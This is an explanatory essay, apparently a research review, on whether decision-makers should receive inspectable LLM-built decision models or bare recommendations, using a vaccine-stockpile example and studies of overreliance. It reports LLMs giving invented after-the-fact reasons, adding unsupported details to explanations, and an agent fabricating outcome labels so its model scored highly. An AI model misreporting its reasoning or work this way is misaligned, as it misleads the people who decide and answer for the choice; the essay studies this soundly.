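# Human oversight of decision models built by AI systems

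## Recommendations, decision models and how AI systems build them

A decision model sets out someone's options, objectives and uncertainties, and the relations between them, explicitly enough to calculate the consequences of each option. Health economists use such models to work out which drugs a public health system should pay for, and electricity companies use them to schedule power plants. Most people who build them are specialists. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of users of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, in which 81% held advanced degrees and nearly half had specialised in operations research.

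Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write prose, mathematics and code, now help build decision models. A user describes a problem in ordinary language and the LLM drafts the model. An LLM agent, which also runs tools over many steps, can then load data, run the calculation and write up the result. The user may receive the model, data and calculations behind the result, or only the name of the recommended option. It is an empirical question whether people who receive the model understand its assumptions and limits better than people who receive only the recommendation. The answer matters because a person is still responsible for the choice.

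That person is the decision-maker, the person or body with authority to choose and the duty to answer for the choice. An expert modeller is a person trained to build and test decision models, such as a decision analyst, operations researcher, statistician or health economist. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* describes how the two have traditionally worked together. The decision-maker uses the model to explore different assumptions about the future, and the modeller advises on the process. They aim for a "requisite" model, one sufficient in form and content to resolve the problem. An LLM can supply a model without advising the decision-maker on the process.

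This matters most when decisions are high-stakes, meaning that a wrong choice can seriously damage someone's health, safety, family or livelihood, or commit large public sums that are hard to recover. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) applies the term to child welfare, healthcare and employment. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early system for making decisions with LLMs, draws a similar line between single decisions in which a poor choice has serious consequences and the many in which it does little harm.

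### A worked example

Suppose a health authority is deciding whether to buy a vaccine stockpile for 40 million. A severe outbreak has a probability of 0.2 and would cost 300 million without the stockpile. The vaccine would cut that loss by 80%. The authority wants to minimize expected cost, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability.

Without the stockpile, the expected cost is 0.2 × 300 = 60 million. With it, the authority pays 40 million for certain and still bears a fifth of the loss if the outbreak comes, so the expected cost is 40 + 0.2 × 300 × (1 − 0.8) = 52 million. Buying lowers the expected cost by 8 million, so the recommendation is to buy.

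Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or structure to see whether the preferred option changes. In this example, it is easy to do by hand. Buying is worthwhile only if probability × loss × effectiveness exceeds the price, and the current figures are 48 million against 40 million. With everything else fixed, not buying becomes the better option if effectiveness falls below 40 / (0.2 × 300) = 2/3, or if the outbreak probability falls below 40 / (300 × 0.8) = 1/6. Smaller errors can have the same effect when combined. At an effectiveness of 70% and a probability of 0.19, each figure is still above its own threshold, but not buying is slightly cheaper (57.0 million against 57.1 million).

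The model omits a manufacturer's offer of a reserve contract, which would cost 10 million now and another 50 million if the authority used it. The doses would arrive later than stockpiled ones, so they would cut the loss by only 60%. The expected cost of this option is 10 + 0.2 × (50 + 300 × 0.4) = 44 million.

| Option | Cost with no outbreak (probability 0.8) | Cost with a severe outbreak (probability 0.2) | Expected cost |
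|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0 | 300 million | 60 million |
| Buy the stockpile | 40 million | 100 million | 52 million |
| Sign the reserve contract | 10 million | 180 million | 44 million |

The contract beats the stockpile by as much as the stockpile beats doing nothing, and the stockpile would have to be more than 93% effective to match it. The old thresholds also no longer apply. In the two-option model, buying the stockpile and not buying it cost the same at an outbreak probability of one sixth. At that probability each costs 50 million, while the contract costs about 38 million. The contract is the cheapest of the three options at any probability between 1/13 and 3/11.

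A reader of the two-option model can see that it depends on effectiveness and outbreak probability, but the contract appears nowhere in it. Although the arithmetic is right and every input is visible, changing the inputs cannot add a third option. The list of options is a structural assumption, which is a choice about what the model contains and how its parts connect, rather than the value of one input.

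Some structural assumptions are visible, such as the model's aim of minimising expected cost. A reader who notices this can object that the authority should care more about the worst case, in which it would pay 100 million with the stockpile and 180 million with the contract. But a reader cannot see from the model that the contract is missing. It was dropped during problem formulation, which turns a practical question ("how should we prepare for an outbreak?") into a defined target, set of options, measure of success and population.

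### What an AI system can hand over

An AI system could answer the authority's question about the stockpile in four forms. The least informative is a bare recommendation, which names an option, such as buying the stockpile, without the model or reasoning that produced it. The authority can follow or ignore the recommendation but cannot check how the system reached it. The obvious danger is overreliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong.

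The system might add an explanation, which is text or graphics that give reasons for an output but may not match how the system produced it. The reason "A severe outbreak would cost far more than the vaccine" is sensible and true, but it would also be true if the outbreak probability were 0.1, when buying the vaccine is the wrong choice. Citing earlier research, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *IDEA* that the reasons an LLM writes down are often rationalisations after the fact. An LLM's prose and code can also be inconsistent. In some of the responses that Zhang and Coston collected, the LLM acknowledged a methodological problem in the text but left it unsolved in the code.

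An inspectable model is a decision model whose structure, inputs and calculations the user can read, rerun and change. How much the user can change varies a lot. *Simulation Agent* (Kleiman, Frank and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a user asks in plain language for a different scenario, and an LLM agent edits the input files, reruns the simulation and reports what happened. The simulation's internal code does not change. Someone with this kind of access to the stockpile model could find both thresholds in a few minutes but could not add the contract.

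Users can also see an input without knowing what it does. Kleiman and colleagues give the example of a parameter named "choiceFunction" that takes the value 1, 2 or 3. Each number selects a different algorithm, and a user without the documentation cannot tell which.

With an editable model, the user can also change the structure, and the recommendation then follows from the changed version. A system by He and colleagues builds such a model. It has an LLM propose yes-or-no factors that bear on a decision, then asks the LLM how likely an outcome is under up to 256 combinations of those factors. The system fits a logistic regression to the answers, which gives a formula that turns weighted factors into a probability. Users can read the weights, change them, and add or remove factors. In the paper's loan-approval example, setting the weight on credit history to zero raises one applicant's probability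 of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%.

Telling the LLM to ignore credit history is less reliable than deleting it from the fitted model. He and colleagues tried instructions of this kind on three sizes of the open model Qwen-3, and the instructions removed between 6% and 43% of a factor's influence, depending on the model and the style of prompt. Deleting the factor from the fitted model removed all of it, by construction. Those LLMs were small, and stronger ones may follow such instructions better, but users can't verify this as they can verify that a factor has no weight in a formula. The guarantee covers only the formula, which is fitted to the LLM's judgements, and the LLM itself is unchanged.

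*ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring chains of argument, separates the two jobs more sharply. The user describes a new fact, assumption or rule in plain English, and an LLM translates it into a formal statement. The user sees the exact statement before it takes effect, and a separate program without an LLM works out what follows. Users can also make edits by hand. This kind of access would let the authority add a row for the reserve contract, but only if someone there had thought of it.

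### The kinds of decision model

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision that can be solved by calculation. Its nodes stand for decisions, uncertain events and the value of the outcome. Its arrows show what the events and the value depend on, and what the decision-maker knows when making each decision. *Decision programming for mixed integer multi stage optimization under uncertainty* defines solving the diagram as finding the best strategy. A strategy specifies which alternative to choose at each decision node for every state of information the decision-maker might be in.

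*Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) presents the form as one that computers can process and that people at any level of technical skill can easily understand. A small influence diagram for the stockpile has a decision node (buy or not), an uncertainty node (severe outbreak or not) and a value node (total cost), with arrows from the decision and the outbreak to the cost. No arrow runs from the outbreak to the decision, because the authority has to choose before it knows whether a severe outbreak will occur. Adding the reserve contract requires a second decision node, for whether to call on the contract, rather than just another alternative at the first. An arrow runs from the outbreak to this second node, because the authority makes that choice after the outbreak has begun. Much of the contract's appeal comes from this later choice, since 50 million of the price is due only when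 the vaccine is worth having.

An optimisation model has variables that someone can set, an objective to minimise or maximise, and constraints that any acceptable answer must satisfy. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the variables are which power plants run in each of five hours and how much each produces. The objective is to minimise the cost of generation and start-ups, and the constraints require enough output to meet demand with some capacity in reserve. A program called a solver then finds the cheapest schedule that meets the constraints.

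Cost-effectiveness models compare treatments by what they cost and how much health they yield, usually so that a health system can decide what to reimburse. Many are Markov models, which move a group of imaginary patients between health states (in remission, relapsed, dead) with a given probability at each time step. In *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) stress how much the findings depend on local costs, current estimates of effectiveness, and which rival treatments the modeller included.

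A simulation imitates how a system changes over time. A user learns about a choice by running the simulation under different conditions. The health authority's figure of 300 million could come from a simulation of how the disease spreads.

A predictive risk model uses a person's records to estimate how likely a bad outcome is. The caseworker or clinician who acts on the score supplies the options, because the model contains none. How useful the score is therefore depends on whether the model predicts the outcome that matters to their choice.

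That condition often fails because of decision dependency, which means that past decisions changed the outcomes recorded in the model's training data. One of Zhang and Coston's settings is child-welfare screening, where a worker takes a call about a child and either screens the case in for investigation or screens it out. The worker needs to know the risk if nobody intervenes, but the records mix children whose families were investigated and received services with children whose families had neither. Suppose that 100 children look alike on paper. The agency investigated 50 of them, and 10% of those later came back to its attention. It screened out the other 50, and 40% of those came back. A model trained on all the records predicts a 25% risk, which fits the records well but badly understates the 40% risk for a similar child who is screened out.

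In symbols, let X be the child's recorded characteristics, Y the recorded outcome, and Y(0) the outcome that would follow without intervention. The worker needs the expected value E[Y(0) | X], and a model trained on everyone estimates E[Y | X]. One remedy is to train only on cases without intervention, which Zhang and Coston write as T = 0, because

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

The equation holds only under certain assumptions, and two are the most important. First, among children with the same recorded characteristics, the agency's choice of whom to investigate must be unrelated to how they would have fared without an investigation. Second, the agency must sometimes have screened out children of every kind the model will be used to make predictions about. Caseworkers would violate the first assumption if they acted on something absent from the records, such as the tone of the caller's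 voice. Inspecting the code would not reveal this, just as inspecting the stockpile model does not reveal the contract.

### How an LLM builds a model from text

*LAMDA*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Decision Analysis* whose name stands for "large LAnguage Model as Decision Analyst", describes a workflow for building influence diagrams from text. The workflow prompts an LLM for the elements of a diagram, verifies them, and has the LLM regenerate where there are problems. People then review and refine the result. The workflow's diagrams led to better decisions than LLMs made on their own.

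Prompting for elements means asking the LLM to pick out of a text, such as a memo about the vaccine, the decision, the uncertain events, the things the authority values, and the arrows between them. How well this works depends heavily on the memo. *Exploring The Feasibility Of Generative Artificial Intelligence In Replicating Health Economic Models* (Samur, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested a platform that runs on GPT-4 by having it rebuild a Markov model of ulcerative colitis from the published article. The platform extracted the costs and quality-of-life values well, but it misread the article's brief descriptions of the health states and transition probabilities and produced states that conflicted with one another. It did considerably better with a detailed technical report on the same model, though it still failed to extract some of the transition probabilities correctly.

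A diagram also needs numbers, but memos tend to express likelihood in words. *DeLLMa* has the LLM rate each possible value of an unknown on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely" and then looks up a number for each phrase in a fixed table. The choice of table can change the decision. If the memo describes a severe outbreak as "unlikely", one table might turn that into 0.2 and another into 0.15, and the authority should buy the stockpile at 0.2 but not at 0.15. He et al. estimate the conversion from the LLM's pattern of answers instead of fixing it in advance.

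Sometimes the source text omits a number the model needs. Hawkins and colleagues, some of whom work for the drug company Viatris, asked ChatGPT 5 to rebuild a published cost-effectiveness model of the antidepressant venlafaxine. The code ran the first time but did not reproduce the published results. When asked which inputs the article did not state, ChatGPT named the relapse rate on placebo, background mortality and the price of the drug. It then offered to work backwards to plausible values, and the model matched the published results when it used them. The match does not establish that these values are correct, because several combinations of the three unknown inputs could produce the same totals. A reader who sees only the finished model would want to know which numbers came from the article and which were chosen to match its results.

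Verification is easiest for rules that follow from the model's form. A program can check that the arrows in an influence diagram don't form a loop, that the probabilities at each node add up to one, and that every combination of choice and event has a cost. If a check fails, the LLM tries again. The two-option stockpile diagram passes all these checks.

Plenty of models with an outright mistake still run without an error. In Xiao and colleagues' power-plant example, reserve capacity is supposed to come from the plants selected to run, but the formula, as printed, adds up the unused capacity of every plant, running or not. A solver would accept this formula, and the resulting schedule could rely on spare power from plants that are switched off.

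He and colleagues have their LLM check for omissions too. The LLM rewrites or drops any factor that makes no difference to the outcome, and it adds a factor for any piece of information in the case description that matches none of the existing ones. It repeats these steps until nothing changes. This would catch a reserve contract that the first draft missed, but only if the memo mentioned it.

Once the diagram is complete, ordinary software can do the rest. In the notation of *DeLLMa*, where θ is a possible state of the world, C is the text the user supplied, π(θ | C) is the probability of that state given the text, and U(θ, a) is how good action a turns out to be in it, the expected utility of an action is

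U(a) = Σ π(θ | C) × U(θ, a), added up over all the states θ,

and the recommendation is the action with the highest total. The stockpile sum is the same formula with costs in place of utilities and the lowest total winning.

Liu and colleagues describe their process as "human-auditable", meaning that a user can look at the forecasts and utilities and identify why the system chose as it did. The audit covers what the LLM contributed, but the list of actions comes from the user's prompt, and no later step in *DeLLMa* adds to it. *DeLLMa* also treats the unknowns as independent of one another to keep the computation simple, which users can see if they know to look for it. For a vaccine that could be a poor assumption, because a new strain may be both more dangerous and a worse match for the stored doses.

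That leaves human review, and *LAMDA* treats its diagrams as drafts for people to review. In the paper's most realistic trial, the workflow produced a diagram from discussions among groups of disease-control experts about a hypothetical pandemic. A conference talk on *LAMDA* describes an extension that merges opinions from several sources. This is useful when experts disagree, and it may widen the range of options in the text before modelling starts.

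People can also get involved earlier. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, studied LLMs that turn legislation into working decision rules. The paper recommends that legal experts first specify the relevant inputs and possible outcomes, that the LLM then draft the logic between them, and that the experts verify and refine the draft. In the stockpile example, someone who knows vaccine procurement would list the options before the LLM writes anything.

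*LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) compares questions written by an LLM with questions written by people for building a model of a research team's funding decisions. The two sets were broadly comparable, but the LLM's generic question about potential partners missed a dimension that an expert in the field would include. Without expert review, such a gap makes the model "internally consistent but externally incomplete", like the stockpile model with two options.

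## The case for giving decision-makers a model they can inspect

Supporters of inspectable models can accept that a model may leave out the reserve contract. They argue that a health authority can dispute, test and repair a model it can inspect, but if it receives only a recommendation to buy, it can do little except follow or reject it.

### Disagreements, thresholds and values

Suppose two officials disagree about the stockpile. If all they have is the recommendation, they can only argue about whether to buy. If they also have the model, they can go through it line by line and may find that they differ only on the outbreak probability, which one puts at 0.2 and the other at 0.12. They can then take that question to an epidemiologist.

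*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes a project in New York in which Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from very noisy records, some from the 1880s. The team used logistic regression, which was simple enough to discuss with the power engineers, and the engineers' comments helped the team troubleshoot the data and refine the problem. The engineers would have had much less to correct if they had seen only a list of dangerous manholes.

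Sensitivity analysis can show that a disagreement doesn't need settling. If the second official's figure were 0.25, both officials' figures would be above the two-option model's threshold of one sixth. Both should then buy, and they should spend their time on something other than settling the difference.

Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, makes a broader version of this argument, using a distinction Steve Bankes drew in 1993. People can treat one model as a stand-in for the real system and consult it for an answer, or they can assume that many models are plausible and run lots of them to see where the conclusion changes. Chen's example is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which households prefer neighbours like themselves. Users who vary the strength of that preference can see that even a mild one is enough to segregate a city, which a single run would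 not show. Chen worries that people who use simulations built from LLM agents read one story at a time and judge whether it is plausible, so they never learn which conditions matter. Chen also concedes that exploring a model can produce false confidence as easily as insight.

A model also has to include an explicit objective. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that plans a student's degree by minimising the gap between the skills the courses teach and the skills one chosen job requires. Students who read this objective can argue that a degree should prepare them for more than one job. They may not realise that the plan involves a value judgement if they are only told to take Cybersecurity.

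### Auditing and updating

An LLM can give different answers to the same question. Ordinary code gives the same output whenever it has the same inputs, so an auditor can rerun last year's decision even if the developer has since withdrawn the LLM that wrote the code. A wrong formula repeats its error every time, but correcting the formula once fixes every case.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on legal rules such as those for citizenship and benefits, treats this kind of audit as part of what makes a decision high-stakes, because a regulator or court may want to know which rules led to the result. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) summarises the division of labour as "Predict with the LLM, calculate with code, decide with the human". *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) describes a system for pricing travel orders that works roughly this way.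 The LLM extracts facts from the order and selects among set options, a conventional program does all the arithmetic, and staff can override the result at three levels.

There is some evidence that an inspectable model removes a common kind of error. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) found that frontier models failed mainly at computation rather than judgement, and that a deterministic layer eliminated the computational failures. People can then concentrate on checking the judgements.

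A saved model is also easy to update. If the price of the vaccine rises from 40 million to 50 million, the authority can change one number and see that buying is no longer worthwhile, since the expected saving is only 48 million. *ORPilot* (2026), which describes a tool for building optimisation models with an LLM, distinguishes changes to a model's data from changes to its structure. When only the data change, the tool solves the saved model again without calling the LLM. A structural change, such as a rule that no supplier may provide more than 40% of purchases, requires editing the saved model, which is much simpler for an LLM than writing a model from scratch.

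### Supporting the person's own reasoning

Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, objects to recommendations for a different reason. Zhang calls a system "recommendation-centric" if its main function is to give a finished recommendation that the user accepts or rejects. The user had no part in producing the recommendation, so they must check it by reasoning backwards from the conclusion, which adds to the work of making the decision. On easy decisions, people often already know the answer and can spot bad advice. On hard decisions, where they most want help, they have little to compare the advice with and tend to go along with it.

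Explaining how the AI system reached its output doesn't necessarily solve this. Airline pilots told Zhang that they would not trust such a system blindly but also didn't want to question its advice case by case. They worried that it would become a burden in complicated situations, when they were already busy.

Zhang's alternative is "process-oriented support", which helps people with the difficult parts of their own reasoning. When a flight has to divert, pilots find it hard to collect the facts from many sources but fairly easy to choose an airport once they have them. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a tool that keeps information on nearby airports in one table throughout the flight and flags possible problems.

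In a flight simulator, 32 professional pilots tested versions of the tool. In one scenario, Hanover looked like the best airport, but the AI system's evaluation ignored heavy traffic there. Pilots who received only recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than pilots who had a plain table with no AI. Pilots who received continuous hints were more likely to avoid Hanover than those who received only recommendations, but pilots with the plain table avoided it most often. The hints therefore reduced the harm from the AI system's omission but did not remove it.

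Zhang's framework also requires much of what an inspectable model offers. Users should be able to see what the system is calculating and steer it when it doesn't fit their intentions. The system could let them edit the criteria, add airports, and add a column for unusual factors. A pilot could use that column for traffic at Hanover, much as the authority could add a row for the reserve contract. The system makes recommendations only after the user has set the criteria.

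It would be better for officials to set the options and objectives themselves, then use the model to work through the consequences. If an LLM instead gives them a finished model with a "buy" recommendation, they still have to check it by working backwards from that recommendation.

In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) tested an LLM version of the idea on investment decisions. One assistant recommended funds to buy. The other asked participants to write down their own plan and reasons, then added feedback. With the second assistant, participants ended up with slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. But participants found that the first gave them more fresh ideas, and they were evenly split on which they preferred. Fresh ideas are valuable to someone who has overlooked an option, as the authority has.

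### Having the LLM write the rules

When there are thousands of similar cases, an LLM can judge each one, or it can write rules that ordinary code applies to all of them. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tried the second approach on venture capital, where investors want to predict which founders will succeed. The data covered 4,500 anonymised founders, of whom 9% had succeeded, meaning their company was sold, went public or raised more than $500 million.

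The LLM, GPT-5.2, received profiles of 120 founders, half of them successful, and wrote 30 rules in Python, each of which is true or false of a given founder. One rule checks whether the founder attended a top-50 university and has already sold a company or taken one public. Code then applied every rule to every founder. If the LLM had applied the rules itself, it would have made 135,000 separate judgements, any of which might change if repeated.

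A statistical filter kept the rules that matched between 1% and 50% of founders and whose matches succeeded significantly more often than average. A logistic regression gave each remaining rule a weight. The LLM then received a report on where the rules had failed and wrote 30 more.

In the results below, precision is the share of selected founders who succeeded, and recall is the share of successful founders the method selected. F0.5 combines the two and gives more weight to precision.

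| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier venture capital firms | 23.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o judging each founder | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% |
| o3 judging each founder | 43.2% | 7.4% | 21.5% |
| LLM-written rules, first round | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| LLM-written rules, second round | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% |

Mahesh and colleagues conclude that their rules outperform GPT-4o, though in the second round the rules did so on precision but not on F0.5. The second-round figures also seem inconsistent, since a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 16.3% would normally give an F0.5 of about 30%. In addition, the filter used the outcomes of all 4,500 founders, including those on whom the team later tested the weighted rules, which probably inflated the rules' scores. A cautious conclusion is that the rules did about as well as GPT-4o, which is now an old model. GPT-5 reached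 a precision of 59%, though with an F0.5 of only 16%.

The case for the rules depends more on an investor's ability to inspect and edit them than on these scores. In the second round, the rule most strongly associated with success selects founders in the security industry with technical security experience, who succeeded at 6.5 times the average rate. But it matches only 0.38% of founders, about 17 people, which is below the filter's minimum of 1%. An investor who reads the rule and its statistics can question whether it deserves any weight, and delete it. If o3 favoured the same founders for the same flimsy reason, the investor might never find out.

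The choice of F0.5 is also open to challenge. Mahesh and colleagues favour precision because false positives waste investors' time, but a firm more worried about missing a great founder could set the threshold differently.

### Asking why and what if

Most people can't read optimisation code, so an inspectable model may be of little use to them without help. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets other people ask about an expert's model in plain English. For a "what if" question, the system changes the inputs and solves the model again. For a "why not" question, it adds a constraint that forces the user's alternative into the solution, then solves again.

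In one example, a user asks why the plan includes neither a steam boiler nor a furnace. The explanation is that including at least one of them would raise the lowest possible cost from $0.673 million to $1.329 million. If the authority asked why it shouldn't do nothing about the outbreak, the same method would compare 60 million with 52 million.

For small changes, OptiChat can use dual values, which come from solving a linear model and show how much the best result would change if a limit moved by one unit. Dual values don't work this way in models with whole-number decisions, such as whether to build a plant, so OptiChat tells the user this and suggests trying a specific change instead. *pyoptexplain* (2026) describes a software library that similarly reports only the quantities that the model and solver support, and doesn't approximate the rest.

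An LLM without such tools may make up a reason. Lera-Leri and colleagues asked one why a degree plan did not put Programming Fundamentals in semester 3. It answered that this would violate the prerequisite timing of other subjects placed earlier in the plan, but semester 3 was allowed and would have been just as good. The researchers' method adds the student's alternative to the model, requires a result at least as good as the original, and looks for a minimal set of conflicting constraints. If there is no conflict, the alternative is equally good; otherwise, the LLM puts the conflicting constraints into words.

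The LLM does this better when it also receives a graph of how the constraints are connected. In the degree-planning test, its explanations mentioned 84% of the relevant reasons with the graph and 64% with only a list. For project scheduling, the figures were 85% and 69%. The tests used GPT-4o, and newer LLMs may invent fewer reasons. The method's advantage is that the reasons come from the model's constraints, and someone else can check them by running the solver.

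The LLM still has to translate the user's question into a change to the model, and it can get this wrong. Chen and colleagues tested OptiChat on 172 questions about 24 models. With o3 as the LLM, OptiChat answered 88.9% correctly, but only 78.4% of the "why not" questions, for which the LLM has to write new constraints. Most of the errors with o3 were logical. For example, a constraint might not capture what the user meant, so the user gets a correct calculation for the wrong question. Without prewritten functions, accuracy on sensitivity questions fell from 94.4% to zero. OptiChat also leaves general questions about the model to the LLM alone, so some of its answers aren't based on a new calculation.

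*Decision Information Meets Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system called Explainable Operations Research. It edits the model's code to fit the user's question, solves the new version, measures how much the model has changed, and explains the result. On 300 questions about 30 problems, it reached the right result 95.3% of the time with GPT-4 Turbo and one worked example, compared with 88.0% for the same LLM without the system. It can add, change or delete constraints, but it assumes the decision variables stay the same, so it is not designed to add something like the reserve contract.

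The system's explanations can mix calculated results with invented details. In one case, a user asks what happens if an airline limits itself to 15 aircraft of one type and 30 of another. The explanation correctly reports the solver's result, a cost increase from $200,000 to $215,000. It then suggests that the limits might be due to maintenance, although the user gave no reason for them, and rates the impact as about 8 out of 10 without stating a formula. Experts gave the explanations more than 9 out of 10 on average, but Zhang and colleagues had first excluded every case where the modelling was wrong.

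The measure of change also needs careful interpretation, because it counts edits to the model regardless of their importance. In the stockpile model, a single edit to the outbreak probability can reverse the recommendation.

### Are readable models less accurate?

A decision-maker might reasonably prefer an opaque system that is right more often. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that simple, readable models generally predict less accurately than complex ones, a trade-off he called the "Occam dilemma". He also observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the "Rashomon effect".

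Rudin replies that the Rashomon effect largely removes the dilemma. Many outcomes are noisy, meaning two people with identical records can end up differently. No model can predict such outcomes very well, so many models perform about equally. If that group is large enough, it probably includes some simple models, because simple functions can often closely approximate complicated ones. In the manhole project, complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

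Rudin also thinks Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow. In a linear model, risk has to rise or fall steadily with age, but other models that fit on a sheet of paper can let it fall and then level off. Breiman's method for building decision trees used shortcuts because computers in 1984 were slow, but modern programs can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) also holds that high accuracy does not require giving up interpretability, particularly on tabular data (data arranged in rows and columns).

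The founder test gives this reply mixed support. Success is noisy and the profiles are structured, yet o3 and GPT-5 were more precise than the rules of Mahesh and colleagues. They also missed more of the successful founders. Another set of LLM-written rules, in *LLM-AR* (2025), reached 59.5% precision on founders, so high precision doesn't seem to require an opaque model.

Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, where the input usually determines the right answer, so the argument doesn't extend to every kind of data. A loan decision based on income and repayment history may not need an opaque model, but one that depends on a long letter from the applicant might. An LLM could record a few facts from the letter and pass them to readable rules that determine the decision, but someone would then have to check those facts against the letter.

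## The case that inspection is not enough

Sceptics doubt that a busy loan officer would check those facts against the letter, and they have similar doubts about decision models in general. They accept that people can do more with a model than with a bare recommendation, but they expect people to overlook what the model omits, lack the time to check what it includes, and trust it because it looks orderly. They also worry that people who can challenge a model's advice will reject good advice for bad reasons.

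### Readers don't notice what is missing

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus one for "all other problems". Some participants saw a version without three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch they could see.

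*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures for one of the shortened trees. People with the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and another 39% to the three branches missing from the shortened tree. People with the shortened tree should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed only about twice 7.8%, even though they had read that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. An "other options" row in the stockpile model might do just as little to make officials think of the reserve contract.

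People with partial information can also feel fully informed. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. Some read the arguments on both sides and others read only one side. The one-sided readers rated their information as just as adequate as those who read both sides did, and were more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). They were also about 33 percentage points more likely than people who had read both sides to favour the option their article supported.

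*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) found the same weakness in people reviewing an LLM's work. Ten marketing and sales professionals read plain-English accounts of eight data analyses, which the researchers had checked against the code. The participants knew the AI often made mistakes, and the best reviewers earned a bonus. They sometimes caught faulty logic, but none named a variable that the LLM should have added to its sales model. Although anyone in marketing knows about holidays, most also failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored them.

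### Checking takes time and skill

Someone who asks an LLM for a decision model because they can't build one may not be able to check it either. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that the research tasks most worth delegating to AI agents are also the hardest to check. Judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data requires the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) adds that better AI may increase the work of checking, because it produces more interconnected material and leads people to work in fields they don't know.

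In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a technology company build a model with an AI agent in 30 minutes. The model had to predict which employees would leave, but the data did not record who had left. Without human direction, the agent invented a rule to label employees as leavers, then trained a model to predict those labels from the same columns the rule used. The model scored above 90% for accuracy because it had learned the agent's rule.

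Participants who understood their work well finished an average of 30% of the task, while those who understood it poorly finished 76%. Two designers submitted complete analyses but couldn't explain how their models worked or say that the crucial data were missing. An official with a deadline may have to choose between finishing the analysis and understanding it. Some people may not try to check at all. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI system for literature reviews reported high trust in its summaries even without further human checking.

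### Orderly work is persuasive

The way a model divides up a problem can change what people believe about it. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a cause of car failure more important when a fault tree showed it as two branches instead of one, even though the extra branch contained no new evidence. An LLM that split "vaccine side effects" into four lines and left "outbreak losses" as one could influence officials in the same way, even if its arithmetic were correct.

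In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, 15 participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of the models had the circular design. None of the participants with little data-science experience noticed the circularity in their own model. Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results, but their work was no better.

Persuasion is not always harmful. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports that AI analyses improved people's accuracy overall, although some people changed their answers because the analysis seemed expert or drew attention to one striking cue. Sceptics of inspection need to show only that an orderly presentation is poor evidence that a model is right.

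### People override good advice

The best argument for showing an official only the recommendation, without the model behind it, applies when the system has already proved accurate. Suppose the system is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the official overrides it in 20. If the overrides are random, the official reverses 18 right answers and corrects 2 wrong ones, which leaves 74 right. To match the system's accuracy with 20 overrides, the official would have to catch all ten of its mistakes. Seeing the model gives the official more to object to, which helps only if most of the objections are to wrong answers.

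Research on real decisions suggests that people often judge poorly when to overrule a model. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites work on hiring in which managers often overruled an algorithm out of personal bias rather than because they had information it lacked. It also cites a study of judges in which nearly every judge would have done better by always following the algorithm. In a field experiment at a fashion company, employees were more willing to accept advice from a model they could not interpret than from one they could.

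The argument depends heavily on the testing, because people also accept bad recommendations. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people questions about obscure film details that the AI almost always got wrong, and let them decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined 17% of the questions and got 28% right. People who could consult the AI declined 1% and got 10% right, yet average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones raised accuracy with AI to 17%, still well below the accuracy of people without AI.

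### How advice can stop a useful search

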